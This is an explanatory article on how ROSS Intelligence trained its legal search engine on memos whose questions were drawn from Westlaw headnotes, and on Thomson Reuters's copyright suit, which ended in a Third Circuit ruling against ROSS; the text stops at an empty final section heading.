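# How ROSS Intelligence built its legal search AI from memos based on Westlaw headnotes

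## What are Westlaw headnotes, and what did ROSS set out to build?

ROSS Intelligence was a start-up that sold a search engine for American law. A lawyer typed a question in plain English, and the engine returned passages from courts' written opinions, ranked by how well they answered it. To train the engine to recognize good answers, ROSS bought about 25,000 "bulk memos", each containing a legal question and four to six passages from opinions. The memos' writers based thousands of the questions on headnotes, short statements of law that editors write for Westlaw, the subscription legal research service of the media company Thomson Reuters. Thomson Reuters sued ROSS for copyright infringement in Delaware in 2020. On 29 September 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS. Law360 reported in *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* that this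 was the first US appellate ruling on whether a company may train AI on copyrighted material without permission.

Some of the facts are settled, but others appear only in a brief that one company wrote to persuade the court. *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) gives the Third Circuit's account of the facts, and ROSS did not contest on appeal that the memo drafters had copied headnotes. The headnotes and questions at issue remain under seal, and both companies redacted parts of their appeal briefs.

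### Free opinions that are hard to search

No one can hold copyright in a judicial opinion in the United States. The Supreme Court held this in *Wheaton v. Peters* (1834) and again, for state court opinions, in *Banks v. Manchester* (1888). But in *Callaghan v. Myers* (1888), the Court held that a reporter, the person who compiles and publishes a court's decisions, can hold copyright in explanatory material he writes himself.

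Both companies accept the two 1888 rulings but draw different conclusions from them. Thomson Reuters argues in its *Page Proof Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2025) that *Callaghan* protects headnotes by name, and that the Supreme Court repeated the point in *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020). ROSS Intelligence, in its *Redacted Page Proof Brief for Appellant*, cites the same 2020 decision for the principle that "no one can own the law", and argues that a headnote is too close to the opinion for anyone to own.

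According to ROSS Intelligence, commercial publishers compiled early American opinions into volumes, but lawyers could find a relevant case only if they already knew of it or came across it while browsing. Two New York attorneys, Benjamin and Austin Abbott, responded with an index that grouped cases by legal topic and principle. West Publishing began in 1882, according to Canada's National Magazine. It bought the *United States Digest* in 1889 and, ROSS says, modelled its own classification on it. Thomson Reuters dates Westlaw, the online service, to 1975. Colorado Lawyer reports that Thomson Legal Publishing bought West in the late 1990s.

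Computers made browsing unnecessary, but much of the difficulty of legal research remained. An opinion mixes the facts of a dispute, the parties' arguments, earlier decisions and the judge's own rulings, often over dozens of pages. Judges also word the same rule differently. ROSS's collection alone held about ten million opinions.

### Headnotes and the Key Number System

Westlaw's editors deal with this by picking out the points of law in each opinion that a later reader may want to find. Each point becomes a headnote. According to the record quoted by Montgomery-Reeves, a headnote explains "what the law is in the abstract" or the result that the law compels on the facts of the case. It omits the judge's reasoning and bare statements of fact. Headnotes appear above the opinion on screen, and clicking one takes the reader to the passage that supports it. These links are editorial work too,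 since an editor decides which passage is the authority for each headnote.

Westlaw also files every headnote under its Key Number System, a numbered scheme of legal topics and subtopics. As the trial judge explained in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Bibas, 2023), clicking the key number brings up a list of cases that make the same legal point. So a lawyer who has found one useful headnote can find decisions from other courts and decades without guessing what words those judges used.

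KU Law's *The Great Headnote/Key Number Confusion* shows how fine the divisions are with the code 92k3278(1). The 92 stands for the topic of constitutional law, and the rest narrows it to equal protection, then race, national origin or ethnicity, then education, and finally public elementary and secondary education in general. Colorado Lawyer reports that the whole scheme has over 450 topics and over 100,000 key numbers.

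Editors keep revising the Key Number System. *Dan Dabney on reclassifying headnotes in the Key Number System*, a post on Thomson Reuters's blog Legal Current, describes moving 300,000 headnotes during a revision of the election law topic. In the same year, the editors merged "schools" and "colleges and universities" into a single topic, "education".

### How an editor writes a headnote

Montgomery-Reeves sets out the main written guidelines that Thomson Reuters's editors follow. Headnotes should be clear and concise, and where possible no longer than 800 characters (roughly 130 words). They should include only the facts essential to the point and convey what matters most in the opinion. Accuracy comes first, so editors generally follow the court's language, but each headnote must also "make sense to a reader who doesn't have the opinion".

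A sentence taken from the middle of an opinion often doesn't make sense on its own. It may refer to "this statute" or "the test above", or depend on a fact from three pages earlier, so the editor has to supply what is missing. Thomson Reuters says its editors, who are lawyers, also choose which points deserve a headnote, how many headnotes an opinion should have, which passage each should link to and which key number it should carry. It cites two declarations by Laurie Oliver, a manager in its case editorial group, and says ROSS never rebutted them.

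Headnotes vary a good deal in how closely they follow the opinion's wording. The one under 92k3278(1) states that "separate but equal" has no place in public education, since separate facilities are inherently unequal. Those are almost exactly the Supreme Court's words in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954). The editor reordered one sentence and joined it to the next.

In its brief, Thomson Reuters used a headnote whose wording differs more from the court's opinion. It summarizes a long passage about time limits for lawsuits, in which the court discusses several earlier cases, including one about a city's sixty-day notice rule for injuries. The headnote reduces this to one sentence on the difference between a "cause of action", meaning the act or omission that breaches a duty, and a "right of action", meaning the right to sue. Thomson Reuters describes this as synthesizing a complex passage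 into a single abstract principle. That description is reasonable up to a point, but the company picked the example, and the headnote's opening words closely follow a line the court quoted from an 1888 decision.

The distance between a headnote and the judge's words matters because copyright protects only original works, meaning those their authors created independently and with at least a small degree of creativity. ROSS Intelligence argues that headnotes aren't original because West trains its editors to stay with the judge's words and depart from them only to clarify, so any creativity in a headnote belongs to the judge. Thomson Reuters answers that two lawyers who annotate the same opinion will write different headnotes, and that its rival Lexis does have different ones. ROSS's description fits the *Brown* headnote well but the one about causes of action less well, and it barely addresses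 how editors choose which points to headnote.

The companies had a similar argument about the Key Number System. ROSS told the trial court that a rote computer program makes most of the organising decisions and that the top-level topics largely match ordinary law-school courses. Thomson Reuters replied that its employees make creative decisions when they update the system. It also points to an admission by ROSS's library expert, Richard Leiter, that there are other ways to organise the law.

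Thomson Reuters has registered its copyright in Westlaw. Bibas quotes the registration as covering "original and revised text and compilation of legal material", which includes the headnotes and the Key Number System. Montgomery-Reeves adds the synopses that editors write for the top of an opinion. The company disclaims any part of the work that a US government officer or employee prepared as part of official duties, which includes federal judges' opinions. The disclaimer does not mention state judges, but *Banks* had already held that no one can copyright their opinions.

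In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Bibas (2025) noted that Thomson Reuters had submitted copyright registrations from 1981 to 2019. A registration made within five years of first publication counts as evidence that the copyright is valid, but a defendant can rebut that by showing that the work lacks originality. In his earlier ruling, Bibas also treated works from before 1927 as in the public domain.

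### From keywords to questions

Lawyers traditionally search a database of opinions with a Boolean query, which joins keywords with operators such as AND, OR and NOT. Suppose a lawyer wants to know whether a tenant may stop paying rent when the heating fails. The query might be `tenant AND rent AND (heat OR heating) AND withhold`. It will miss an opinion about a "lessee" in an "uninhabitable" flat, and it will return opinions in which all four words appear but the heating has nothing to do with the rent. The lawyer has to guess which words the judge used and then read through the results.

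ROSS's developers wanted the computer to do that work. In an interview for The Varsity's *U of T students place second at IBM Watson University Competition* (2015), developer Shuai Wang gave the example of asking Google for "any restaurant but a pizza restaurant" and getting a list of pizza restaurants. A keyword engine matches "pizza" and "restaurant" and ignores "but". A program that analyses the sentence can, at least in principle, exclude pizza restaurants.

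Thomson Reuters says it made plain-English search available across Westlaw in 2010, and that Lexis also offered it by then. ROSS Intelligence nonetheless calls its product the world's first AI legal search engine to take a question in plain English and return ranked excerpts from opinions as answers. If that claim is true, the new feature must have been returning passages that answer the question instead of a list of cases to read. Thomson Reuters launched a comparable product, WestSearch Plus, in 2018, and Montgomery-Reeves states that Thomson Reuters trained it on the company's own headnotes.

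ROSS wanted to build a "natural language search engine" that would "avoid human intermediated materials", phrases that Bibas took from the parties' filings. Users would enter questions and get back quotations from opinions, with no editor's commentary. Because the engine only returned passages that judges had already written, it was not generative AI, which composes new text or images. The aim of avoiding human intermediaries applied to what users saw but not to the training, which relied on bulk memos that lawyers wrote using other lawyers' headnotes.

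### From a student contest to a company

The idea for ROSS came out of a university course. In 2014 IBM invited ten universities to build applications on Watson, the question-answering computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The University of Toronto was the only Canadian university among them, and it ran the contest as a half-year, fourth-year course, according to Luke and Sproule's *Elementary, My Dear Watson*. Five Toronto teams competed in December, and the winner, a research assistant for lawyers called "Ross", went on to the final in New York in January 2015. It came second to the University of Texas at Austin, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T team takes second place in IBM Watson challenge* (2015).

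ROSS Intelligence names Andrew Arruda, Jimoh Ovbiagele and Pargles Dall'Oglio as its founders. Montgomery-Reeves writes that three computer science students at Toronto founded the company, but the University of Toronto described Arruda as an alumnus. The university's reports from the time list two more members of the contest team, Shuai Wang and Akash Venkat, who studied at the Faculty of Information.

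The prototype covered only Ontario corporate law. The team loaded Watson with decisions and statutes, and the program answered questions with a confidence percentage. The university also said it predicted the outcome of cases. The Varsity had printed the same claim but withdrew it two days later, clarifying that ROSS did legal research. Ovbiagele told the newspaper that the team had chosen law because IBM was already working in medicine and finance. Venkat added that Watson handled unstructured data such as legal text well.

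ROSS Intelligence says that its founders built the search product in 2014, while Thomson Reuters says that ROSS entered the market in 2015. Both can be right if the first date refers to the contest prototype and the second to a commercial service. Reports from the time support that reading. In January 2015 Ovbiagele said that the team was "preparing for launch", and in November SC Lawyers Weekly (2015) was still describing what lawyers "would be able" to do with ROSS. ROSS also joined Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had helped to launch Airbnb and Reddit. Its brief cites an October 2017 *Wall Street Journal* report that ROSS had raised $8.7 million in a Series A, usually a start-up's first large round of investment.

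ROSS Intelligence says that it eventually "moved on" from Watson and built its own engine using neural language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to represent meaning as numbers. It gives no date, but the change must have come after November 2015, when SC Lawyers Weekly described a product that ran on Watson.

Thomson Reuters seems to allege that ROSS's first product had no actual AI algorithm, but the public cannot see the evidence. It quotes ROSS's early promise of "faster and more accurate" answers through AI, begins to state what the problem was, and then redacts the explanation. The text resumes with ROSS wanting to train "an actual AI algorithm".

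### Learning from labelled examples

An engine like the one ROSS wanted learns from training data, meaning examples of inputs paired with correct outputs, because a programmer cannot write rules for every legal question. For a search engine, each input is a question and a passage, and the output is a label for how well the passage answers the question. During training, the program scores each pair, compares its score with the label a person gave, and adjusts itself to reduce the difference. After many thousands of pairs, it has learned patterns that it can apply to new questions. The training data must include poor answers as well as good ones so that the program can learn to distinguish them. The memo drafters therefore labelled each passage great, good, topical or irrelevant.

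Opinions alone do not provide such examples, since judges do not attach questions and grades to their paragraphs. This is why Thomson Reuters insists that ROSS, which already had its collection of opinions, "did not need the law" and needed legal analysis. A headnote with its link is nearly a finished example, because rephrasing the headnote as a question makes the linked passage an answer that a trained editor has already chosen.

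### The dispute in dates

ROSS's main defence was fair use, the rule of US law that permits some copying without permission, depending on the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. The courts have ruled on that defence by summary judgment, a decision without trial that a judge may give when there is no genuine dispute over any fact that could change the outcome.

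- December 2014: the Ross team wins the University of Toronto round of IBM's Watson competition.
- January 2015: the team comes second in the New York final.
- 2015: ROSS enters the legal research market, by Thomson Reuters's account.
- October 2017: the *Wall Street Journal* reports ROSS's $8.7 million funding round.
- 6 May 2020: Thomson Reuters sues ROSS in the federal court in Delaware, as reported the same day in Bloomberg Law's *Thomson Reuters Sues Ross Intel for Infringing Westlaw Copyright* (2020).
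- 25 January 2021: the start-up files ROSS Intelligence's *Amended Partial Answer and Defenses and Amended Counterclaims* (2021), in which it denies using a Westlaw customer "illicitly and surreptitiously".
- 25 September 2023: Bibas largely denies both sides summary judgment and leaves the main questions to a jury.
- August 2024: Bibas postpones the trial on the eve of its start, a step that LawNext (2025) called mysterious at the time, and later invites new arguments.
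- 11 February 2025: Bibas revises his earlier ruling, finds that ROSS infringed 2,243 headnotes and rejects its fair-use defence.
- 4 April 2025: Bibas halts preparations for trial so that ROSS can appeal at once.
- 11 June 2026: three Third Circuit judges hear the appeal. The law firm Stevens & Lee, in *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*, judged them sceptical of ROSS.
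- 29 September 2026: the Third Circuit upholds the ruling of February 2025.
- 7 October 2026: ROSS asks for time until 3 November to seek a rehearing by the full court, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026).
- November 2026: ROSS urges the full court to take the case, on the ground that the three judges "asked the wrong question" at every turn, as Law360 reported in *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

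## Why did ROSS buy its training data from LegalEase?

ROSS had plenty of law to search before it bought any memos. ROSS and Thomson Reuters agree that ROSS got its roughly ten million judicial opinions from suppliers other than Westlaw. In a statement published the day after Thomson Reuters sued, ROSS founders Andrew Arruda and Jimoh Ovbiagele wrote that the company had spent over a million dollars on primary law, the text of the law itself, from companies such as Casemaker and Fastcase. Artificial Lawyer's *ROSS Fires Back At Thomson Reuters Over Data Case* (2020) includes the full statement.

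According to ROSS Intelligence, an open-source keyword tool could already pull passages from those opinions that might answer a user's question, but it only matched words. The founders wrote that ROSS needed "legal questions mapped directly to passages from case law" to train its engine to do better. The passages had to come from opinions in ROSS's own database because the founders wanted the engine to answer straight from primary law.

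Westlaw's editors had already matched points of law to passages on a very large scale. In the Third Circuit's transcript of the June 2026 appeal hearing, *Thomas Reuters Enterprise Centre GMBH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), ROSS's lawyer Mark Davies put the number of headnotes at 28 million.

### What did ROSS ask Thomson Reuters for?

Thomson Reuters refused a request from ROSS, but has described that request in different ways. Its *Complaint* (2020) alleged that ROSS had asked for "access to Westlaw" and that West had refused because it doesn't give competitors access to its products. In its 2025 appeal brief, Thomson Reuters says that ROSS asked for a Westlaw "subscription", and later in the brief that ROSS "was refused a license".

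According to *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not*, Jenner & Block's summary of Bibas's 2025 ruling, ROSS sought to license Westlaw's content to train its search function. The ABA Journal's summary of the ruling reported that Westlaw had refused to license its headnotes to ROSS because ROSS was a competitor.

The difference matters because a subscription would not have given ROSS the right to train on headnotes. Under the standard terms, which Thomson Reuters quoted in its complaint, subscribers may not transfer Westlaw data in bulk or use it in any way that could replace Westlaw's products. They may store only insubstantial portions, for a matter they are actively handling. So a company that asked for a subscription rather than a training licence was asking, at least on paper, to look things up and not to use the headnotes as raw material.

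The documents suggest that ROSS asked for a subscription rather than a licence. Thomson Reuters uses "subscription" where it describes the request and cites the exhibits. It uses "license" where it likens ROSS to the defendant in an earlier case, who asked for a licence, didn't get one and obtained a copy from someone else. The company also notes that customers license Westlaw's content through their subscriptions, so a refused subscription is, loosely, a refused licence. In its complaint, it had treated the two separately, alleging that ROSS asked for access and also knew that West would not license its content for a competing product.

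ROSS may still have explained its training plans when it made the request, and the exhibit would probably show whether it did. Thomson Reuters cites the exhibit again when it argues that ROSS acted in bad faith, but redacts its account of what ROSS learned. Neither the complaint nor the brief gives a date for the request.

Thomson Reuters says ROSS then tried to reach Westlaw through someone else. Its sentence about this begins "When ROSS asked its", and the rest is blacked out. Further on, Thomson Reuters says that ROSS induced "first" another party, whose name it also redacts, "and then LegalEase" to get it access. In a commentary on the redactions, Xira (2025) asked who the unnamed party was.

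According to the Third Circuit transcript, Judge Emil Bove asked about the evidence of bad faith and mentioned ROSS's communications with the law firm Dentons and with "another party about trying to get these in the first instance through them". The redacted name is probably one of those two, although Bove did not say so. Davies did not deny the communications, but answered that they had no bearing on fair use and that the courts could deal with them in the separate litigation over licence violations.

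Thomson Reuters adds that a ROSS employee later signed up for Westlaw. It redacts how the employee did so, but elsewhere in the brief it accuses ROSS of trying to get access "under false identities".

### Why Thomson Reuters would not sell to a rival

Thomson Reuters refused ROSS a license under its general policy of not licensing Westlaw content to competitors. Neither company disputes that the policy exists, though ROSS objects to it and Thomson Reuters defends it.

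In its appeal brief, Thomson Reuters says it refused ROSS because it was using the headnotes and Key Number System to develop its own algorithms and did not want competitors to build comparable ones. It says it also wanted to choose when and on what terms to enter the market for AI training data. This account relies partly on testimony from the company's damages expert. In its complaint, Thomson Reuters gave a simpler reason, which was that ROSS was a competitor. The refusal may therefore have had little to do with AI training when the company made it, even if one effect was to keep rivals away from the training data.

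How far Thomson Reuters had got in training its own AI is also in dispute. The company says it launched WestSearch, which ranked results with AI and did not require Boolean queries, four years before ROSS's founding. Isabel Moulinier, its vice president of applied research for AI, testified that the company trained Westlaw's AI on Westlaw content, though a redaction removes part of the sentence describing her testimony. WestSearch Plus, its question-answering product, followed in 2018.

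Davies disputed that this was the same thing. According to the transcript of the Third Circuit hearing, he said the only evidence of AI on Westlaw's side concerned an algorithm from 2011 that the company had not updated since. When Montgomery-Reeves asked whether Thomson Reuters had trained WestSearch Plus on its headnotes, Davies replied that it used them "to just reach other headnotes", not to find opinions. Dale Cendali, for Thomson Reuters, said the company had trained on its headnotes four years before ROSS existed.

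The two lawyers seem to have been talking partly about different products, since the 2011 date fits WestSearch, not WestSearch Plus. Davies said that ROSS used neural networks, programs made of many connected layers of simple calculations, and that older AI was a different technology. Cendali's answer does not make clear how much the earlier product resembled what ROSS was building. Montgomery-Reeves did not adopt Davies's distinction in the court's opinion, which lists WestSearch Plus among the products that Thomson Reuters trained on headnotes.

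ROSS complains that a company with such a policy can use its headnotes as a "lock" on future research tools. Thomson Reuters replies that ROSS already had the opinions and could have analysed them itself, and that ROSS came to appreciate exclusivity once it owned the memos. The next words are redacted, but they describe something ROSS "specifically did not want". Xira's commentary suggested that ROSS was trying to keep the memos from its own competitors, and noted that this would be somewhat ironic.

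### The LegalEase contract

LegalEase did legal research and writing for clients. West had no objection to it as a customer because it did not sell a search engine. LegalEase had subscribed to Westlaw since 2008, according to Thomson Reuters.

Thomson Reuters alleges that LegalEase had worked with ROSS since at least October 2015, but in the statement that Artificial Lawyer reprinted, ROSS's founders said that they "started work" with LegalEase in 2017 to build datasets. Both dates could be right if LegalEase did other research for ROSS before then, but neither side says what that work was.

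LegalEase's use of Westlaw suggests that the large project began in mid-2017. Thomson Reuters says LegalEase had averaged about 6,000 transactions a month, counting every search and every document viewed, printed, downloaded or emailed. The number rose steeply from about July 2017, eventually reaching about 236,000 a month, nearly five times the average for the AmLaw 100, a ranking of the largest US law firms. In an interview that July, LegalEase said it was supplying "tons and tons of legal research" to a machine learning company, which Thomson Reuters identifies as ROSS. West sent a letter on 4 January 2018 ending LegalEase's subscription from 17 January.

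According to its appeal brief, ROSS Intelligence paid LegalEase $1,000,000 for 25,000 questions and 100,000 to 150,000 graded answers, about 50,000 pages in total. That is $40 for each memo, made up of a question and its answers, or roughly $7 to $10 for each answer. In its brief, Thomson Reuters agrees on the 25,000 memos but redacts the price, which ROSS had disclosed two months earlier.

This was a lot of money for ROSS, equal to more than a tenth of the funding round that the *Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2017, but it paid for little work on each memo. A drafter who cost LegalEase $20 an hour would have used up the whole $40 in two hours, before LegalEase paid its overheads or its subcontractor. In that time, the drafter had to settle on a question, find four to six passages from opinions and grade them. LegalEase therefore had an obvious reason to look for ready-made questions,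 whether or not ROSS told it to.

In May 2020 ROSS published the statement of work, the part of the contract that sets out what the contractor must deliver. LawSites' *ROSS Comes Out Swinging, Vows to Fight Thomson Reuters Lawsuit Alleging Data* (2020) describes the document, in which ROSS asked LegalEase to research various legal topics and write memos, each with a research question, a reference list and four to six quotations from case law that answered the question. The document did not name a database or explicitly suggest that LegalEase should supply copyrighted material.

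LawSites also reports that the document called for 120,000 memos, nearly five times the number in the court record. That many memos would have contained at least 480,000 quotations. The companies may have scaled back a larger plan, or LawSites may have mistaken the number of answers for the number of memos, since 120,000 is within the range ROSS gives for answers.

### What did ROSS know?

ROSS's account of the memos has changed. In a press release of 7 May 2020, ROSS Intelligence (2020) quoted Arruda as saying, "We never asked for or used proprietary data from Westlaw". By the time of the 2023 ruling, ROSS admitted that headnotes had "influenced" the questions but maintained that lawyers had ultimately drafted them, according to JD Supra's *Fair Use Question Goes to Trial in AI Copyright Lawsuit*. In its 2025 brief, ROSS Intelligence wrote that it "later learned" that the questions came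 from a small fraction of Westlaw's headnotes, without saying when. At the 2026 hearing, Davies opened by saying that ROSS had "first adapted a headnote into a question", without mentioning LegalEase.

The changes make the early denial unreliable, at least the claim that ROSS had never used Westlaw's material. They don't prove that anyone lied in 2020, because a company can learn more about its own data during a lawsuit.

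The founders' best evidence was an email exchange that LawSites quotes. A ROSS engineer told the project lead that LegalEase's files included "a lot of what seems to be Westlaw headnotes, footnotes, and other stuff". The engineer wanted cases without this material because it was "added noise". The project lead passed the request to LegalEase, which answered, "Yes. We can do that." The founders described this as ROSS immediately telling LegalEase not to send proprietary information.

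The emails support a narrower claim. In the lines ROSS chose to publish, the engineer complained about noise in the data but did not mention copyright or West's terms. The request was also about "cases", meaning whole opinions with Westlaw's additions still attached. Bibas's 2023 ruling says that LegalEase separately sent ROSS 500 opinions with their headnotes and key numbers, and the request was probably about those. ROSS says it did nothing with them. Removing the headnotes from opinions would not have changed the memos whose questions were reworded headnotes.

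Arruda also argued that Westlaw's material would have been useless. ROSS Intelligence said in the press release that training on it would be counterproductive, because the engine was meant to extract answers from the law, not write editorial ones. That argument makes sense if the headnotes are the answers, but the memos used them as the source of the questions and took the answers from opinions, as ROSS wanted.

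The emails show that someone at ROSS recognized Westlaw material in LegalEase's deliveries, and that the project lead knew of it. Bibas adds that LegalEase sent ROSS a list of 91 topics from the Key Number System. ROSS admits that it "considered" them when drawing up its own 38 topics for an experimental project that it later abandoned.

ROSS Intelligence says it expected LegalEase's attorneys to cite cases and allowed them to use any "reliable" legal database. Many lawyers would consider Westlaw reliable, and a subscriber may use it to research a legal question for a client. By ROSS's account, it bought research from a firm that had its own tools and let the firm choose its method. LawSites's description of the statement of work fits this account.

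Thomson Reuters says that ROSS gave more specific orders, but the key sentence in its brief is redacted after the words ROSS "directed LegalEase to use". The missing words could be "Westlaw", which would mean that ROSS named the database, or "West headnotes", which would mean that it chose the method as well. Thomson Reuters cites exhibits, including deposition testimony, for that sentence and for the contract. It also reproduces parts of the instructions that drafters followed, including a "Best Practices Guide for ROSS Intelligence". But it attributes those guides to ROSS's contractors, and the title alone doesn't show that anyone at ROSS read or approved them.

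LegalEase has said little in public that helps either side. It told reporters that the claim against ROSS was "misleading and inaccurate", according to Legal IT Insider's *ROSS*. But it had just settled its own case with Thomson Reuters, which had sued it in 2018. LawSites reports that LegalEase agreed to an injunction that stops it from reproducing Westlaw content, sharing its login details or using bots on the service. National Magazine dates the injunction to 5 May 2020, the day before Thomson Reuters sued ROSS. Arruda argued that Thomson Reuters had already subpoenaed ROSS's emails and work product in the LegalEase case and found no evidence against ROSS. ROSS said it had spent over $100,000 complying.

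The unredacted evidence is fairly strong that ROSS knew it could not get its own access to Westlaw, and that it later saw signs of Westlaw in what LegalEase sent. The evidence that ROSS ordered questions made from headnotes is weaker. ROSS had good reason to ask where 25,000 questions were coming from, but none of the published emails includes that question.

On appeal, ROSS did not contest that the actions of LegalEase and its subcontractor, Morae Global, were attributable to ROSS, so Montgomery-Reeves could treat the copying as ROSS's own without deciding who gave which instruction. What ROSS knew is still relevant to the separate claim that it interfered with LegalEase's contract.

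### Could ROSS have written the questions from the opinions?

In the Third Circuit transcript, Judge Montgomery-Reeves asks ROSS's lawyer, Davies, whether ROSS could have taken the same opinion and formulated its questions from that. "We could have taken the exact and formulated. Yes," Davies replied.

Thomson Reuters says that ROSS's AI expert, Karl Branting, had already conceded under questioning that ROSS could have developed its analysis or its platform independently. On two pages of its brief, Thomson Reuters cites six lines of the transcript for this statement. On a third page, it cites the same lines but redacts what they contain. It also redacts a further answer by Branting and one by ROSS's market expert, Alan Cox, about the memos. In 2025, Bibas also held that ROSS could have created for itself anything that Thomson Reuters had created.

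Davies conceded that the questions could have been drafted from opinions, but not that this could have been done as quickly or cheaply. A drafter who starts from an opinion has to read it, choose a point and phrase that point so that it stands on its own. A Westlaw editor has already done this for every headnote. One witness in the case called headnotes "an easy way" of framing questions. ROSS says that using them let LegalEase concentrate on finding and ranking the answers.

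Cendali told the judges that ROSS "didn't need to copy us. They just wanted to." ROSS could perhaps have paid more for each memo, or bought fewer of them. It had the opinions, and LegalEase had people who could read them. ROSS would mainly have lost time and money, a serious loss for a start-up trying to get a product working before its funding ran out. Thomson Reuters also spends time and money when it pays editors to write headnotes.

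Davies answered that starting from the opinions would have made no real difference because, in his view, West's editors had only copied the judges' work. Bove tested this on a headnote from an opinion called *Seymour*, which ROSS had chosen as an example of West copying an opinion closely. Bove observed that even there, the editor had picked three sentences out of a paragraph, dropped the citations and condensed the rest. He said ROSS could have gone to *Seymour* and made those choices itself, but instead it "took the headnote".

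## How was a Westlaw headnote turned into a bulk memo?

The memo drafters worked from written practice guides. Thomson Reuters reproduced pages from them in its 2025 appeal brief, including part of the "Best Practices Guide for ROSS Intelligence". Thomson Reuters presumably chose the pages that help it most, but they fit Montgomery-Reeves's account of the memos in the Third Circuit's opinion. They are also the most detailed public evidence of how the drafters worked.

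LegalEase and its subcontractor, Morae Global, started from a topic in Westlaw's Key Number System. They opened the key numbers under that topic, counted the headnotes and divided the key numbers among their staff. A drafter then took a headnote, reworded it as a question, chose passages from opinions and labelled each by how well it answered the question. ROSS received the finished memo as a file with the topic in its name.

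### One memo for each headnote

The planners' rule was to write "a memo for every unique headnote" under a given key number, so they could work out how many memos a topic would yield before anyone drafted one.

One guide uses the example of perpetuities, the rules that limit how long an owner can tie up property for future generations. Perpetuities is topic 298 in Westlaw, and one of its key numbers, "What law governs", covers disputes over which jurisdiction's rules apply. Forty-two cases had headnotes under that key number, so the plan was to write 42 memos.

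Another guide goes through the count step by step for forgery, topic 181. The planner first opens the topic and counts the main key numbers under it, of which there were 19. Clicking on a key number brings up its headnotes. The one for the general nature of the offence had 293, enough for 293 memos. The planner then looks for a plus sign beside a key number, which means that it has further subdivisions. The one for the elements of the offence had 11. (The guide's author swapped Westlaw's terms, calling forgery the "Key Number" and the divisions under it "Topics".)

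At that rate, the planners were in no danger of running out of questions. About 85 key numbers as full as the forgery one would have supplied all 25,000 memos, as would about 600 the size of the perpetuities one. Some key numbers are larger still. Thomson Reuters' original complaint, attached to its *Notice of Document Subpoena to Morae Global Corporation* (2021), gives the example of 1k1.1, a general key number under the topic of abandoned and lost property. It held 603 cases in May 2020.

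LegalEase thus left the choice of questions largely to Westlaw's editors. ROSS had wanted questions "that a lawyer would ask", a phrase Bibas took from the parties' filings for his 2023 ruling. Editors write headnotes for lawyers doing research, so many headnotes would make suitable questions. But 293 headnotes on the nature of forgery must overlap a good deal, because courts repeat the same definition across cases. Drafters who followed the rule strictly would have written many near-duplicate questions, each with its own set of passages.

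The planners' counts were also only estimates. They counted cases for perpetuities but headnotes for forgery, and one opinion can have several headnotes under the same key number.

According to Thomson Reuters, the contractors assigned each key number to an employee. This would have saved time, since a drafter could work through dozens of headnotes on one point without learning a new area of law for each memo.

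Thomson Reuters also says that the contractors took the practice-area labels in the memos' file names from Westlaw's topics. It treats this as copying of the Key Number System, separate from any copying of headnotes. Thomson Reuters does not say in its brief whether the file names included Westlaw's topic numbers. A name such as "181 Forgery" would point directly to Westlaw, and would also have given ROSS a clue to where the memos came from. If the names contained only words such as "forgery" or "perpetuities", which any law library might use, they are weak evidence of copying.

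### Rewording the headnote

The "Best Practices Guide" shows the next stage with a headnote about Nevada law from Westlaw's topic of abandoned and lost property. According to Thomson Reuters's complaint, one branch of that topic covers the nature and elements of abandonment, and it splits into general principles, the owner's intent, and acts and omissions. A drafter follows these branches to a list of headnotes and opens the one assigned.

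At step 6 of the guide, the drafter has "the exact headnote" on the screen. It reads, "Under Nevada law, abandonment of property may be inferred from acts done." This means a court may conclude from owners' actions that they gave up their property, even if they never said so.

Step 7 is to "make the statement a question". The guide's version, which lacks a question mark, is "May abandonment of property under Nevada Law be inferred from acts done." The drafter moved "may" to the front and "under Nevada law" to the middle. The question contains all twelve words of the headnote and no others.

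In his 2025 ruling, Bibas found that LegalEase's guide explained how to create questions from headnotes but also told the lawyers not to simply copy and paste them. He cites the same court exhibit that Thomson Reuters cites for the Nevada example, so the lawyers seem to have received the warning and the example in one document. The example shows how little they had to reword a headnote to comply. Bibas does not explain why LegalEase included the warning. The company may have been worried about copyright, or it may only have wanted the lawyers to write questions rather than statements.

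The method suited some headnotes better than others. The next headnote on the same screen, number 13, concerns the destruction of a replica sixteenth-century Spanish galleon built from a used school bus. It deals with whether it mattered that the trial judge had not instructed the jury on lost profits and punitive damages. Hardly any lawyer would type a question based on that headnote into a search engine. A drafter would have had to remove the facts first, or skip the headnote despite the rule.

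The headnotes and questions in the case are under seal, so Bibas made up an example for his 2025 ruling. He based it on *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court decision that set the modern test for originality. The made-up headnote begins, "Originality, for copyright purposes, means that the work was independently created", and goes on to require a minimal degree of creativity. The made-up question adds "Does" at the start and changes "means" to "mean". The Supreme Court's sentence is longer and contrasts independent creation with copying from other works. Both the headnote and the question leave out that contrast, and an omission of this kind helps to show that a drafter worked from the headnote and not from the opinion.

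In July 2024, Bibas asked ROSS to list the headnotes that it believed were verbatim or nearly verbatim quotations from opinions. One headnote on ROSS's list was about when a court should dismiss a case because a party had failed to pursue it or had disobeyed an order. Thomson Reuters answered in *Plaintiffs' Response to Defendant ROSS's List of Headnotes* (2024) that its editors had written the headnote's opening words to give context, that those words appear nowhere in the opinion, and that the memo question repeated them with only a slight change.

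If that is right, the drafter must have taken those words from Westlaw. With the Nevada headnote, the court may have used nearly the same sentence, in which case the question would resemble both the headnote and the opinion. But Thomson Reuters blacked out the memo question in the public version of its filing, so only the court and the parties can check how closely it follows the headnote.

In 2023 Bibas summarized Thomson Reuters's view that the questions were essentially headnotes with question marks at the end. The Nevada example supports that view over ROSS's claim that lawyers drafted the questions. But it is an example for training staff, and drafters may have reworded other headnotes more freely.

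### What a finished memo contained

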